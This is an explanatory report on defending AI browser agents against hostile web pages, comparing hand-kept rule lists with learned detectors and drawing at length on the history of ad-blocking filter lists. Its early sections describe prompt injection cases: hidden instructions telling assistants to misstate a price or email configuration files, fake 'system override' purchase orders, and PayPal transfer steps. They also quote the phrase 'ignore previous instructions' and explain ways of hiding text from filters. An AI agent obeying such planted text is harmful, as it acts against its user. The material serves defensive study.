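# Curated rule lists and learned models as defences for AI agents against hostile web pages

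## What is a hostile web page, and how could a list or a model protect an agent from it?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing or using tools such as an email account. Strangers write most of the pages it reads, and some of them want the agent to do things its user never asked for. A hostile page contains material meant to make an agent act against its user, whoever put it there.

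There are two broad ways to defend an agent against such pages. People can write and maintain rules that list addresses to refuse, page elements to remove and actions the agent may never take, or engineers can train a model on examples to recognise hostile content. Developers of ad blockers have faced the same choice for years, against an industry with a lot of money at stake, and the history of ad blocking is probably the best record of how the two approaches compare on ordinary web pages.

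### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) divides a browser agent into a user interface, a service that runs the model, and the browsing environment. The browser loads a page and sends the model a description of it. The model picks an action, the browser carries it out and sends back a description of the resulting page, and the loop repeats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists actions such as opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files. These actions are risky because the agent often works in a browser where the user has already signed in to an email account or a bank, and the bank cannot easily tell the agent's clicks from the user's.

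The description of the page may be its HTML, the source code that tells a browser what to display, or only the text extracted from that code. It may instead be a screenshot or the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers build for screen readers, which are programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

The choice matters more than one might expect, as a harmless experiment with rubbish collection shows. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page that listed an annual bin subscription at £52. He put six instructions to AI assistants in it, one of which was to tell him that the subscription was free. This is prompt injection: text or images in a page that an agent takes as instructions, although they do not come from its user. (Some of the other five were nastier, such as emailing his configuration files to an outside address, but his own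 system was the only target.)

Saxton hid each instruction in a different place. The extracted-text column below shows his results. The other columns are based on how browsers normally build each format.

| Where the instruction sat | Full HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTML comment | yes | no | no | no |
| Block styled not to display | yes | yes | no | no |
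| White text on white | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alternative text of an image | yes | no | yes | no |
| One-pixel element hidden from screen readers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Visible note to AI assistants | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) explains that a language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The user's request and a stranger's web page are therefore part of the same input, and nothing reliably marks which instructions came from the page.

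Some formats preserve hints that a sentence was hidden on the page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 injections from live pages, gave 13 models the pages in four formats and asked for summaries, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on extracted text, compared with 1.1% on HTML and 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page. They attribute the difference to extraction removing the markup that shows a sentence was hidden. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, on the raw server response, but a quarter of those runs ended in an error because the input was too long for some models, which makes the format look safer than it is. The models in this test only wrote summaries, so the rates may not hold for agents that click and pay.

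### Kinds of hostile content

The best-known kind of attack is an instruction addressed to the agent, like the one on the bins page. Other attacks use deceptive interface elements. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from earlier research: pop-ups that lure an agent into clicking them, extra forms that get it to type in the user's personal details, and changes to a page's pixels that people cannot see but that steer an agent working from screenshots. Some of these contain no explicit instruction, so a search for suspicious phrases would find nothing in them.

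The remaining kind is false information. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found a phishing site that impersonated a betting platform. Its footer claimed that it was the official site for India and the only one to trust. The company classifies this as prompt injection, but the line works mainly as a false claim. An agent that believes it will send its user to the wrong site while following the user's instructions. This kind looks the hardest to defend against, because a false claim about which site is official has the same form as a true one.

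Real hostile pages mix these kinds. For example, Palo Alto Networks found a page that offered running shoes at half price and also contained off-screen instructions, disguised as a system override, for agents to buy them immediately.

### Who can put it there

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their survey of a large public web crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Commenters and other ordinary users accounted for 1.8%.

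That last figure is easy to underrate, because an operator can put one injection on thousands of pages, whereas a commenter usually leaves a single remark. User contributions were the source of the injections on 81 of 285 hosts (roughly, websites), more than a quarter. These cases are hard for a list of trusted sites to handle, because the site itself may be legitimate.

Injections can also arrive through adverts, which Anthropic lists alongside embedded documents and scripts as places where they can sit. The survey has no separate category for adverts, and it probably missed most of them because its main source holds mostly static pages and adverts tend to load afterwards. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks reported a scam advert for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden text telling AI ad reviewers to approve it. One example of the attack contained 24 separate injection attempts,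 some of them labelled in the code with the hiding method used. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-review system.

### How common injections are on live pages

Khodayari and colleagues have the most useful count. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches by hand, in groups where many followed the same pattern, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

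As an estimate of hostile pages, the number errs in both directions. It is too low because the search could find only explicit text in known wordings, and missed images, most other languages and pages behind a login. It also missed any site that shows one page to crawlers and another to agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose servers already label each visitor as an AI bot or not, which is most of the work such a trick requires. But the number is also too high, because many of the injections are not attacks on a user. With extra finds from two search engines for internet servers, the survey's total came to 15,387 injections, sorted by aim (one injection can have several):

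- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, nearly all by asking for junk such as random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to unmask bots, for example by asking any AI to include a given word in its reply.
- 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate.
- 13 tried to steal data.

In Palo Alto Networks' own security monitoring, requests for irrelevant output are still the most common, at 28.6%, but attempts to destroy data come second at 14.2%, compared with about 1% in the larger survey. A security company's monitoring finds more malicious sites than a general crawl does, so the crawl is the better guide to what an agent would meet by chance.

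The two sources also differ on how often injections are hidden. Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of injections as invisible to people, while Palo Alto Networks found 37.8% in plain view. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Khodayari and colleagues counted faint text and text outside the visible part of the window as hidden, whereas the company counted a line in a page's footer as visible.

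Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found a similar mixture of pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI out, plus a small number of crude attempts at theft or destruction. Its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could amount to very few pages. The newest scan, by Andrews, covers HTTP headers, the metadata that a server sends with each page and browsers do not display. She examined 217 million responses from September 2026 and found 7,959 sites with a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers to other files. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks.

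An agent that visits web pages at random will rarely encounter a prompt injection, let alone a dangerous one. Yet OWASP, which ranks software risks, still puts prompt injection at the top of its list for language models, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). The ranking makes sense given the harm a successful attack could do. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes a live page with step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. An agent with saved payment details could follow those directions, whereas one that can only summarise text could not.

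### Two defences and four yardsticks

An address list, which names domains or URLs to refuse or permit, would keep the agent away from the bins page once somebody had reported it. A rule that deletes invisible elements would remove several of the hidden instructions even if nobody had reported the page, but it would not remove the visible note. An action limit is a fixed restriction on what an agent may do or where it may send data, whatever the page contains. It would stop the agent from emailing the configuration files, but it would not protect against the lie about the price.

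A learned detector is a model trained on examples to label content as safe or hostile. It could flag the visible note, because a council has little reason to address AI assistants on a page about bins. But nobody can tell in advance what the detector will let through, and an attacker can keep rewording the note until it passes. A detector that runs beside an agent and can stop it before it acts is called a guard model.

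Four criteria help to compare these defences: coverage, update speed, resistance to evasion, and governance. Coverage is the share of unwanted or hostile content that a defence catches, and any such content it misses is a false negative. A defence that blocks every page has perfect coverage, so a comparison also has to count false positives, the harmless content that a defence blocks.

Because hostile pages are this rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches every injection and wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand. If eight pages per million contain injections, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight injected pages it caught. Simple phrase matching also produces many false positives. More than half of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were not injections, and Google reports that most hits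 from a naive search are harmless, typically research papers and security articles that quote the phrases. A rule against all text addressed to agents would also block the note that opens Palo Alto Networks' report, in which the company asks AI agents not to follow the commands the report reproduces.

Update speed is how soon a defence changes after a new trick appears. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. For now, though, many injections persist. Khodayari and colleagues found copies from a year earlier for some of the injected pages, and 65.8% of those copies already held an injection.

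Resistance to evasion is how well a defence works against an adaptive attack, which is one made or revised with knowledge of the defence. The scam advert's code, for example, put invisible characters between letters, swapped Latin letters for Cyrillic lookalikes and split commands across several elements. Each of these methods can defeat a filter that looks for fixed phrases.

Governance covers who decides what a defence blocks and how people can challenge those decisions. Many of the injections in the survey came from site owners who did not want AI systems to reuse their material. Somebody has to decide whether an agent should treat these injections as attacks, ignore them or honour them as requests.

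### Why ad blocking is a useful precedent, and where it differs

Ad blockers also have to separate unwanted from wanted material on pages that other people control, without breaking the page. Their main tool is the filter list, a published file of hand-maintained rules for what a browser should block or hide. Researchers have also trained models to do the same job. Because the lists and their changes are public, outsiders can measure how much the lists catch and how quickly maintainers fix them, but nothing comparable exists yet for agents.

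One limit of the comparison with ad blocking is that attackers are willing to break the law. Publishers and ad networks are mostly identifiable businesses with contracts and reputations, and they mostly stay within the law when they try to get round a blocker. An attacker can impersonate a company, break into someone else's site, or abandon a domain the day it is added to a list. Evasion that would be rare in advertising may therefore be routine in attacks on agents.

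The harm from a miss differs even more. A missed ad annoys someone for a few seconds, while a single missed injection can lead to a user losing an account. An ad blocker that caught 99% of ads would be excellent, but the software developer Simon Willison argues that in security a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This seems right for determined attackers. It is too harsh for the static, copied pranks that make up most of what the surveys found, because catching 99% of those would remove nearly all of the nuisance.

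Ads also tend to have a recognisable source. The browser usually fetches them from an advertising company's servers, whose addresses a rule can list, and many sit in page elements with identifiable labels. But an injection may be one sentence in a comment on a respectable site, delivered from the same address as the rest of the page, so blocking that address would block the whole site.

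## How does an ad-blocking filter list work, and how much does it catch?

More than a billion people block ads, about 30% of everyone online, according to eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026). eyeo makes the blocker Adblock Plus, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. A few volunteers maintain EasyList, the most popular filter list.

### Four kinds of rule

A filter list is a text file, usually with one rule per line. The simplest kind is the network rule, which stops a request to a matching web address before the browser loads anything from it. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025) gives the example `||evil-ads.com^`. The two bars make the rule cover the domain and all its subdomains, and the caret marks where the name has to end, so the rule would not block evil-ads.community. Other network rules look for a pattern anywhere in an address, such as `/images/ad/*`. An editor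 can add conditions after a dollar sign, such as `$domain=`, which limits a rule to pages on the sites it names.

Network rules do not work when an ad comes from the same server as the article, because blocking the server would block the article too. A cosmetic rule instead hides a matching element after the page has loaded. Topciu's example, `example.com##.ad-banner`, hides anything on example.com labelled "ad-banner" in the page's code. The browser normally still downloads the hidden element, so hiding it doesn't save data or protect privacy. The rule may not protect an agent either, because the element stays in the page's source, as the hidden instructions did on Saxton's bins page.

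An exception rule lets through something that another rule would block. It starts with two @ signs. For example, `@@||aaxdetect.com/pxusr.gif`, from an eyeo list edited in *Modified filters for AAX ads* (Omelyanchuk, 2022), permits one image file. Adblock Plus checks the exceptions first, and if one matches, the request goes ahead even if a blocking rule would also match.

Some blockers also use scriptlets, small scripts that disable part of a page's own code. Topciu's example is `example.com#%#//scriptlet('abort-on-property-read', 'alert')`, which stops any script on example.com that tries to use the browser's alert function. Scriptlets are useful against pages that restore ads after a blocker removes them. EasyList uses only the other three kinds of rule. uBlock Origin's maintainers keep their own lists for rules that need a more powerful syntax, and prefer to send ordinary fixes to EasyList.

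### A worked example

Suppose a reader opens a page of an invented local newspaper, herald.example, with a blocker that has only four rules:

- `||adnet.example^` blocks everything from an advertising company.
- `/ads/*` blocks any address that contains "/ads/".
- `herald.example##.promo` hides elements labelled "promo" on the newspaper's site.
- `@@||adnet.example/player.js$domain=herald.example` lets the newspaper load one script from the advertising company, because its video player needs it.

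The page has five elements that matter here:

| Element | Source | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banner for a car dealer | adnet.example | The browser never requests it |
| Video player script | adnet.example/player.js | The exception lets it load |
| Box of partner offers, labelled "promo" | The newspaper's server | It loads, and the cosmetic rule hides it |
| Photo of a second-hand bicycle in the classified section | herald.example/ads/bike.jpg | The "/ads/" rule blocks it by mistake |
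| Paid article about a diet pill | The newspaper's server | It appears as normal |

The bicycle photo is a false positive, which an editor could fix by adding another exception. The diet article is a false negative, which is harder to fix because the article comes from the same server as the news and has the same labels in its code, so no general rule separates the two. An editor could block that one article by its address, but only after someone had noticed it. Topciu includes this sort of native advertising among the weaknesses of filter lists.

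### How volunteers maintain EasyList

Rick Petnel created EasyList in 2005 for Adblock, an early browser extension, according to EasyList's history. The project now lists four maintainers, who go by Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718. Users report missed ads and broken pages in the project's forum, on GitHub or by email. An editor then looks at the page, decides whether the project's policy covers the content, and changes the list. The editors prefer reports to ready-made rules because they have to look at the site anyway.

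Each blocker then downloads the new file when its old copy expires, so one repair reaches every user. The file specifies its own expiry time, which in February 2026 was nine days for EasyList's *Anti AI Suggestions*, a supplementary list that hides things like Google's AI Overview. eyeo's *Understanding EasyList* lists uBlock Origin, AdBlock, Adblock Plus, Brave and Opera among the products that use EasyList by default, so several competing products benefit from the same work.

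The best study of the list's growth and use is *Who Filters the Filters*, by Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018). They examined its public change history and found a median gap of 1.12 hours between changes. More than 6,000 people had registered on the forum, but five contributors had made 77% of the 93,858 changes, which gives a few volunteers some power over what many people see.

In February 2019 the list had 71,217 rules, of which 47.3% were network rules, 44.1% cosmetic rules and 8.6% exceptions. Its editors had added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146 over about nine years. *Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of 74,564 rules in May 2024. The list therefore grew by less than 5% in five years, so the editors now seem to remove rules almost as fast as they add them, unless the two teams counted differently.

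### Most rules almost never match anything

Snyder and colleagues also measured how many of the rules are used. They took the 5,000 most popular sites and another 5,000 drawn at random from the rest of the top million. Every day for 74 days in 2018, an automated browser visited each site's front page and up to three pages linked from it, about 30,000 pages a day, and recorded every request without blocking any. The researchers then compared the requests with an up-to-date copy of EasyList. They left out cosmetic rules, partly because hiding an element doesn't improve privacy and partly because the elements on a page change as a person uses it.

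Most of the network and exception rules (90.16%) never matched a request during the period, and only about 5% matched any on an average day. By contrast, 1.83% of the rules matched more than 1,000 times each. One of these, a rule from September 2010 that covers images and frames in folders named "ads", matched 748,330 times.

Older rules did most of the blocking. The editors added 2,202 rules during the study, about 30 a day, and 9.45% of these matched something, close to the 9.84% for existing rules. But among the rules that matched, new ones did so an average of 0.65 times a day, compared with 6.14 for old ones. Snyder and colleagues suggest that the editors had already blocked the most troublesome sources. That seems largely right, since a list that starts with the biggest advertising companies will have smaller and smaller targets left.

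Other measurements gave similar results. *The Mounting Cost of Stale Ad Blocking Rules*, by the same three researchers (Vastel, Snyder and Livshits), describes an earlier one-day version of the test, in which 201 rules did 90% of the blocking. When Böttger and colleagues tested EasyList together with eight regional lists on 1.8 million page visits, 93% of the rules matched nothing and the top 100 rules accounted for 80% of the matches.

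### Why an unused rule may still be useful, and what it costs

The study does not show that the editors could delete nine-tenths of EasyList. Some rules apply to only one site, and a site outside the top 5,000 had only about a 1-in-200 chance of being in the crawl. The crawler also did not log in anywhere, and it connected from Amazon's data centres, which some sites refuse to serve.

Snyder and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they counted every match as equally valuable. A rule that blocks one malicious script may be worth more than a rule that blocks a thousand banners. This matters more for agents than for ad blocking, since a rule against a rare but harmful attack would look useless in a study of this kind.

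Some of the rules surely no longer match anything, though, because advertisers change their addresses or go out of business. Users have little reason to complain about a rule that does nothing. Half of the rules that EasyList's editors eventually removed had been in the list for more than 3.8 years.

Unused rules slow the browser down because it has to hold back each request until the blocker has checked it. Vastel and colleagues found that the Brave browser's blocker took only 0.26 milliseconds per address on average with the full set of rules, but a page can make hundreds of requests. Leaving out the unused rules cut the time to check 200,000 addresses from 51.2 seconds to 8 seconds.

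At the time of the study by Snyder and colleagues, Apple's iOS accepted at most 50,000 rules, and an iPhone X took 7.4 seconds to prepare a list of 40,000. EasyList alone took up most of the 50,000, leaving little room for the extra lists needed by people who browse in languages other than English.

How much memory a filter list needs is less clear. Böttger and colleagues merged their lists into one of 143,654 rules and measured about 8 gigabytes of memory use while their program checked 100,000 addresses. That is implausibly high for a browser extension and probably reflects the test program. They warn that memory use on a real device may differ.

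Snyder and colleagues proposed a modified blocker that checks the common rules before it sends a request and the rare ones while the request is under way. If a rare rule matches, the blocker adds it to the common set for next time. On the same 10,000 sites, this cut the wait by 62.5% and let through only 138 requests that the full list would have stopped. This is a very good trade-off for blocking ads, but it would be a bad one for an agent if the rule against a hostile page was checked late, because the agent may act on the page the first time it loads.

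### Why coverage is hard to measure

To measure a list's coverage, researchers need to know which items on a page are ads, and they usually use the list itself to decide. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of ads that imitate news articles, used the rules of EasyList and uBlock Origin to identify ads. *AdGraph* (2018), which describes a learned ad blocker, took its labels from eight filter lists.

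When researchers test detectors against a filter list, they treat the list as correct, so it has perfect coverage by definition. The test counts a false positive when a detector finds an ad the list's editors missed, and gives credit when it copies their mistakes. Rieder, Raschke and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 59 main studies of detectors for trackers, the scripts and other tools that record what people do online. They found that simple and complex detectors alike had consistently scored in the eighties or nineties. Where the labels came from a filter list, these scores measure how well the detector agrees with the list's editors.

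One remedy is to check by hand the cases where the detector and the lists disagree. *Duumviri* (2024), which presents another tracker detector, found 1,905 such cases and inspected a sample. In some, the lists had missed a tracker, and in others they had broken the page. After correcting for these list errors, the paper estimated the detector's accuracy at 97.44%. Checking by hand is a clear improvement, but it cannot reveal a tracker that both the detector and the lists missed.

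The choice of sites also introduces bias. *AdGraph* used popular sites because list editors seldom visit unpopular ones, so missing rules there would have added many wrong labels to the data. This is sensible for training a model, but it excludes the sites where coverage is probably worst.

The alternative is to define the target by its behaviour. In *From Third-Party to First-Party*, Böttger, Khouja and colleagues (2026) studied cookies, the small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser. They treated a site's own cookie as a tracking cookie if it lasted more than 90 days and held a different value on each of their test machines. They collected 119,912 addresses of scripts that used such cookies. EasyList and EasyPrivacy, its sister list against trackers, would have blocked 27.5% of those addresses.

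*SST-Guard* (2026) reports a far better result for one product, a version of Google Analytics that sends its data through the website's own server. EasyPrivacy blocked 93.5% of those requests. Most sites leave Google's standard address pattern unchanged, so a few rules recognise nearly all of the traffic. But some sites had customised the pattern, and on 166 domains the list blocked nothing. (EasyPrivacy's editors have since added rules for these gaps.)

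The two figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first covers many products and counts each script address once, while the second covers one product and counts every request. Together they suggest that a filter list catches most of what comes in a standard form and much less of what a site has built or altered for itself.

Identifying trackers by their behaviour is also imperfect. About 7% of the cookies that Böttger, Khouja and colleagues checked by hand had no direct connection to tracking. In *Missed by Filter Lists* (2018), which compared the methods on 4.2 million requests, EasyList and EasyPrivacy blocked 15.69% that the behaviour-based method did not flag. All of these figures are about trackers. Ads are harder to identify automatically, because a program can measure how long a cookie lasts but a person has to judge whether an article about a diet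 pill is an ad.

### Coverage outside English-language sites

EasyList is meant for English-language and international sites. Separate groups of volunteers write lists for other languages and regions, and Adblock Plus chooses its default ad list based on the language of the user's browser. The groups vary a lot in size. Böttger and colleagues' study of regional lists counted 62 contributors to the Scandinavian list and two to the Bulgarian one in the year to April 2024.

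The same study tested nine lists, including EasyList, by visiting each region's 10,000 most popular sites from a server in that region. Adding the Japanese list to EasyList raised the number of tracking requests identified per page by 168%. The German list added 47% and the French list 19%, while the lists for Israel and the United Arab Emirates added less than 3%. The number of rules in a list did not reliably predict how many requests it identified. The Japanese list had 5,633 rules of its own, whereas the Chinese list had 18,997 and identified fewer than 1.3% of requests.

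These percentages may not be accurate. One rule in the Chinese list, `.gif|$domain=7mshipin.org|viidii.info`, matched images on 17,275 sites, and the researchers treat it as an editor's mistake. But the rule's `$domain=` condition is written correctly and should limit it to two sites. The test may instead have failed to register which page each request came from, and so applied the rule everywhere. If so, the reported gains from the regional lists are probably too high.

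A small gain is also hard to interpret from a count of blocked requests. EasyList may already catch most of what people in Israel or the Emirates encounter, or the local lists may miss the same things EasyList does.

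## How fast are filter lists repaired, and how do advertisers get round them?

An error in a filter list lasts until somebody notices it, an editor fixes it and people's browsers download the new version. When EasyList blocks harmless content by mistake, noticing the error takes by far the longest of these steps. Fixes for missed ads may not last, because some advertisers try to get round each one soon after it arrives.

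### How long an error lasts

Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks*, studied EasyList from November 2009 to December 2018. They rebuilt 55,607 versions of the list and collected 23,240 topics from its public forum, 17,968 about missed ads and 5,272 about false positives.

To measure how long false positives went unnoticed, researchers took 2,203 pages that users had reported, looked for old copies in the Internet Archive and applied the version of EasyList from just before the fix. This reproduced the error on 570 pages. Users had reported about 15% of these errors within a day, but more than half went unreported for over a month. The true delays are probably longer, since the sample leaves out errors that nobody reported. The study has no matching figure for missed ads, because the data do not include when an ad first got through.

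The editors took an average of 2.09 days to fix a false positive after someone reported it, and 6.05 days to fix a missed ad. A few very slow cases pull up both averages, so the typical fix was quicker. Fixing false positives faster seems sensible, because a broken page is usually worse than a page with an ad on it.

These averages cover only the 5,284 reports that the researchers could match to a specific list change. Of the topics about missed ads, 29% got no reply. Among the missed-ad reports that the editors rejected, 63% lacked enough detail, and 8% came from people whose computers had adware, software that inserts ads into the pages they visit.

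Browsers then had to download the corrected file. EasyList expired every four days at the time, so if downloads were spread evenly, the average user waited about two days for a fix. Adblock Plus later cut the expiry time of its copy to one day.

A typical false positive therefore took over a month to be noticed, and the fix then took about four days to make and deliver. The delay in noticing is a bad sign for any list of hostile pages that relies on users' reports. Users can see ads and broken pages, but few would see an instruction hidden in a page's code, and an agent that obeyed it might not report it.

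### Why fixing one error can cause another

Alrizah and colleagues also attributed the 570 false positives to either the lists' editors or the sites' designers, depending on who had acted second. An error was the editors' fault if a new rule matched an existing element, and the designers' fault if they gave a new element a name or address that a rule already covered. For example, the newspaper's bicycle photo would count against the designers if the rule against "/ads/" was older than the folder. The editors were responsible for about two-thirds of the errors, although the designers caused more on the 500 most popular sites.

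Of the faulty rules, 54% were new ones that editors had written to catch a missed ad. Broad rules caused much of the breakage. Among the faulty rules that matched addresses, 68% matched any address containing a particular piece of text, which can appear on many unrelated sites. Narrower rules are less likely to break something, but they are easier to get round.

Over the nine years, 27 editors added 534,020 rules and removed 448,479 to correct errors, with some rules counted more than once. Snyder and colleagues give far lower totals for a similar period, probably because they compared the list once a day and so missed rules that were added and removed within hours.

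### Pages that detect ad blockers

Some publishers use anti-adblock scripts, which detect a blocker and ask the visitor to turn it off. A common method is to use bait. The site numerama.com, for example, loaded a harmless file called ads.js that set a variable named canRunAds. A general rule in EasyList blocked files named ads.js, so if the variable was missing, the visitor was probably using a blocker. The editors responded with an exception rule that let the file load on numerama.com.

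Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian (2017), in *The Ad Wars*, measured how quickly the EasyList project's rules and an independent list called Anti-Adblock Killer caught up with such scripts. They collected monthly archived copies of the home pages of 5,000 popular sites, from August 2011 to July 2016, and tested each copy against the rules that existed at the time.

EasyList had a suitable rule for 82% of the anti-adblock scripts within 100 days of their appearance on a site, compared with 32% for Anti-Adblock Killer. EasyList already had a suitable rule before the site adopted the script in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for Anti-Adblock Killer. Most sites bought their scripts from a few suppliers, and one general rule against a supplier covers every site that signs up later, with no delay.

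But the faster list, from the EasyList project, caught far less. In July 2016, its network rules matched 16 of the archived sites, while those of Anti-Adblock Killer matched 331. The delay figures also make both lists look faster than they were, because the researchers used the same lists to find the scripts and would have missed any script that neither list ever caught.

### Services that put blocked ads back

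Most visitors who were asked to turn off their blockers left instead, so some publishers hired companies that restore blocked ads without asking. Le, Markopoulou and Shafiq describe the usual method in *CV-INSPECTOR*. A script on the page checks whether an ad is missing. If so, it sends a disguised request to the company's server, which fetches a new ad, disguises that too and sends it back. The script then rebuilds the ad on the page. In one example, the request's subdomain and path were random characters, and the path could be about 6,000 characters long.

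Adblock Plus responded in 2018 with a separate anti-circumvention list, which its own experts maintain and which browsers can download every hour. Le and colleagues examined two years of changes to it. In 2019, the average gap between changes was 2.3 hours, compared with 20 hours for EasyList. (The median for EasyList in the last section was much shorter, because its editors often make several changes in a row.)

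The list stayed at 400 to 500 rules that year, and most changes rewrote an existing rule. One site, reuters.com, led to 671 changes in 17 months, more than one a day. The study doesn't measure how long ads got through between changes, but a site that needed this many repairs must have got round many of them quickly.

Three people did most of this work, making about 12 changes a day between them. They also published every new rule, so the companies it targeted could read it and adapt. This pace seems feasible only against a short list of known opponents. Le and colleagues found that the editors concentrated on sites they already knew about and did less to discover new ones.

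To reduce the workload, the researchers trained a model to spot sites where circumvention had succeeded. Their program loads each page several times with a blocker and several times without, and the model uses differences between the loads, such as unusually random addresses, to detect circumvention. The model was right 93% of the time, and on a set of sites that Adblock Plus monitors, it cut the number of cases that people had to check by 98%. The editors would still have to write the new rules.

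### Changing domains and addresses

The simplest way to defeat a network rule that names a domain is to use another domain. By January 2019, EasyList's editors had added 8,541 domains for a single ad network, PopAds, and removed only 38 of them. Some networks generate domain names at random. In response, EasyList's contributors wrote programs that watch certain sites for new ad servers. As a result, many domains went on the list the same day they came into use.

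Alrizah and colleagues compared traffic at 1,400 ad-server domains before and after filter lists added them, and found a significant change at only 61%. Most visitors don't use a blocker, so a domain's total traffic may hardly change even when the rule works perfectly for those who do. The lack of a significant change at the other domains therefore doesn't show that they got past the blockers. A fall in traffic doesn't show that the rule stopped the ads either, since a network that abandons a listed domain may already be serving the same ads from a new one.

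Advertisers can evade a rule that matches a pattern in a web address by renaming a file or folder. Snyder and colleagues found an ad on etherscan.io that the rule `/images/ad/*` blocked until the site moved it to a folder called "gen". Over 74 days in 2018, they counted 73 cases of this kind, 176 in which a banner's dimensions disappeared from its address, and 1,612 in which the domain changed. Some of these changes may not have been deliberate evasion. For instance, 499 of the domain changes were files that moved from one of Google's ad domains to google.com.

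They found no general tendency for advertisers to change addresses after a new rule. A few determined companies seem to be responsible for much of the evasion. Alrizah and colleagues identified 644 sites that had changed their ads' paths to avoid blocking, and nearly half were clients of one ad network, Yavli.

### Randomising the page's code

Cosmetic rules depend on the labels in a page's code, so a site can defeat them by changing the labels. EasyList had no automatic way to follow such changes. In the 553 cases that Alrizah and colleagues could trace, the editors took an average of 10.3 days to catch up.

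A few sites, most notably Facebook, went further and randomised their labels. Ad blockers responded with a new kind of cosmetic rule that matches an element by its contents, such as a link containing the word "ad". The anti-circumvention list has a stricter version that hides an element only if the word "Sponsor" is visible to the reader. These rules are harder to evade because an ad usually has to look like an ad to people. But they slow the browser down, and the editors use them sparingly.

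In November 2018, editors added rules to the anti-circumvention list that block the script restoring the ads, much like the scriptlets in Topciu's example. They then needed fewer cosmetic rules, because there were fewer restored ads to hide. But to write a script-blocking rule, an editor has to study the site's code and find the part that restores the ads.

### Using the site's own domain

An advertiser can also move its material onto the publisher's domain, where a rule against the advertiser's domain no longer applies. Snyder and colleagues saw this 84 times. In one case, CNN's site switched from loading a file from a Turner address, which EasyList blocked, to loading the same file from cdn.cnn.com. A rule can still match a recognisable path, but a rule against the whole domain would block CNN.

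Some sites put the ad code directly into the page, which leaves no separate script request to block. In May 2018, EasyList's editors began to use a browser security feature, the Content Security Policy, to stop such scripts from running. They applied it to 142 sites within six months. Other sites linked their ads to ordinary content, so that any type of rule that blocked the ads also removed part of the page.

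Advertisers also exploited exception rules. EasyList's editors added an exception for shackvideo.com in November 2010. The domain lapsed in May 2016, and another website then used it to deliver ads until the editors noticed in January 2017. Another exception, `@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`, dated from January 2014 and had no caret to mark the end of the domain name, so it also matched an address that began with "redtube.com.umamdmo.com", which belongs to a different domain. Ads on jpost.com used that address to get through, and the editors discovered the abuse in November 2016. An allowlist for agents would have the same weaknesses, and a lapsed or badly written entry could do much more harm than an unwanted ad.

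A list cannot fix every evasion. Some ad networks sent ads through WebSockets, a type of connection that blockers could not inspect because of a Chrome bug. EasyList's editors listed 291 sites and 137 ad servers that used the trick, but Chrome's developers provided the lasting solution by repairing the bug.

### Disguising a tracker as a subdomain

The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, lets a site make one name an alias for another. The invented newspaper from the last section could make metrics.herald.example an alias for a tracking company's server. The browser then appears to be contacting the newspaper, so a network rule against the tracking company's domain doesn't match. This is called CNAME cloaking, after the type of record that creates the alias. *SST-Guard* cites earlier research that found it on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites.

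uBlock Origin, which has since lost its place in Chrome's extension store under new rules called Manifest V3, introduced a countermeasure on Firefox in 2019. According to Vekaria and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking*, no mainstream browser could detect these trackers by itself at that point. The extension looks up the alias and checks the real name against its lists. This is a good fix, because all the existing rules against the tracking company start to work again and nobody has to write a new rule for each site.

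### Moving tracking to the server

Server-side tracking gets round that fix. The browser sends its data to a server that the publisher controls, which passes it on to the tracking company. *SST-Guard* examined sites that use Google Analytics in this way and found that 73.5% of the subdomains had no alias to look up. Where there was an alias, it usually pointed to a general cloud-hosting service, which a list could not block without breaking many unrelated sites.

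EasyPrivacy still blocked 93.5% of the requests, as the last section noted, because its editors had written rules for the form of the request. Of the 37,585 requests it blocked, 26,533 matched rules for addresses containing "/collect", Google's standard path. A publisher can avoid these rules by choosing another path, as the clothing retailer Pimkie did with "/czi4bu".

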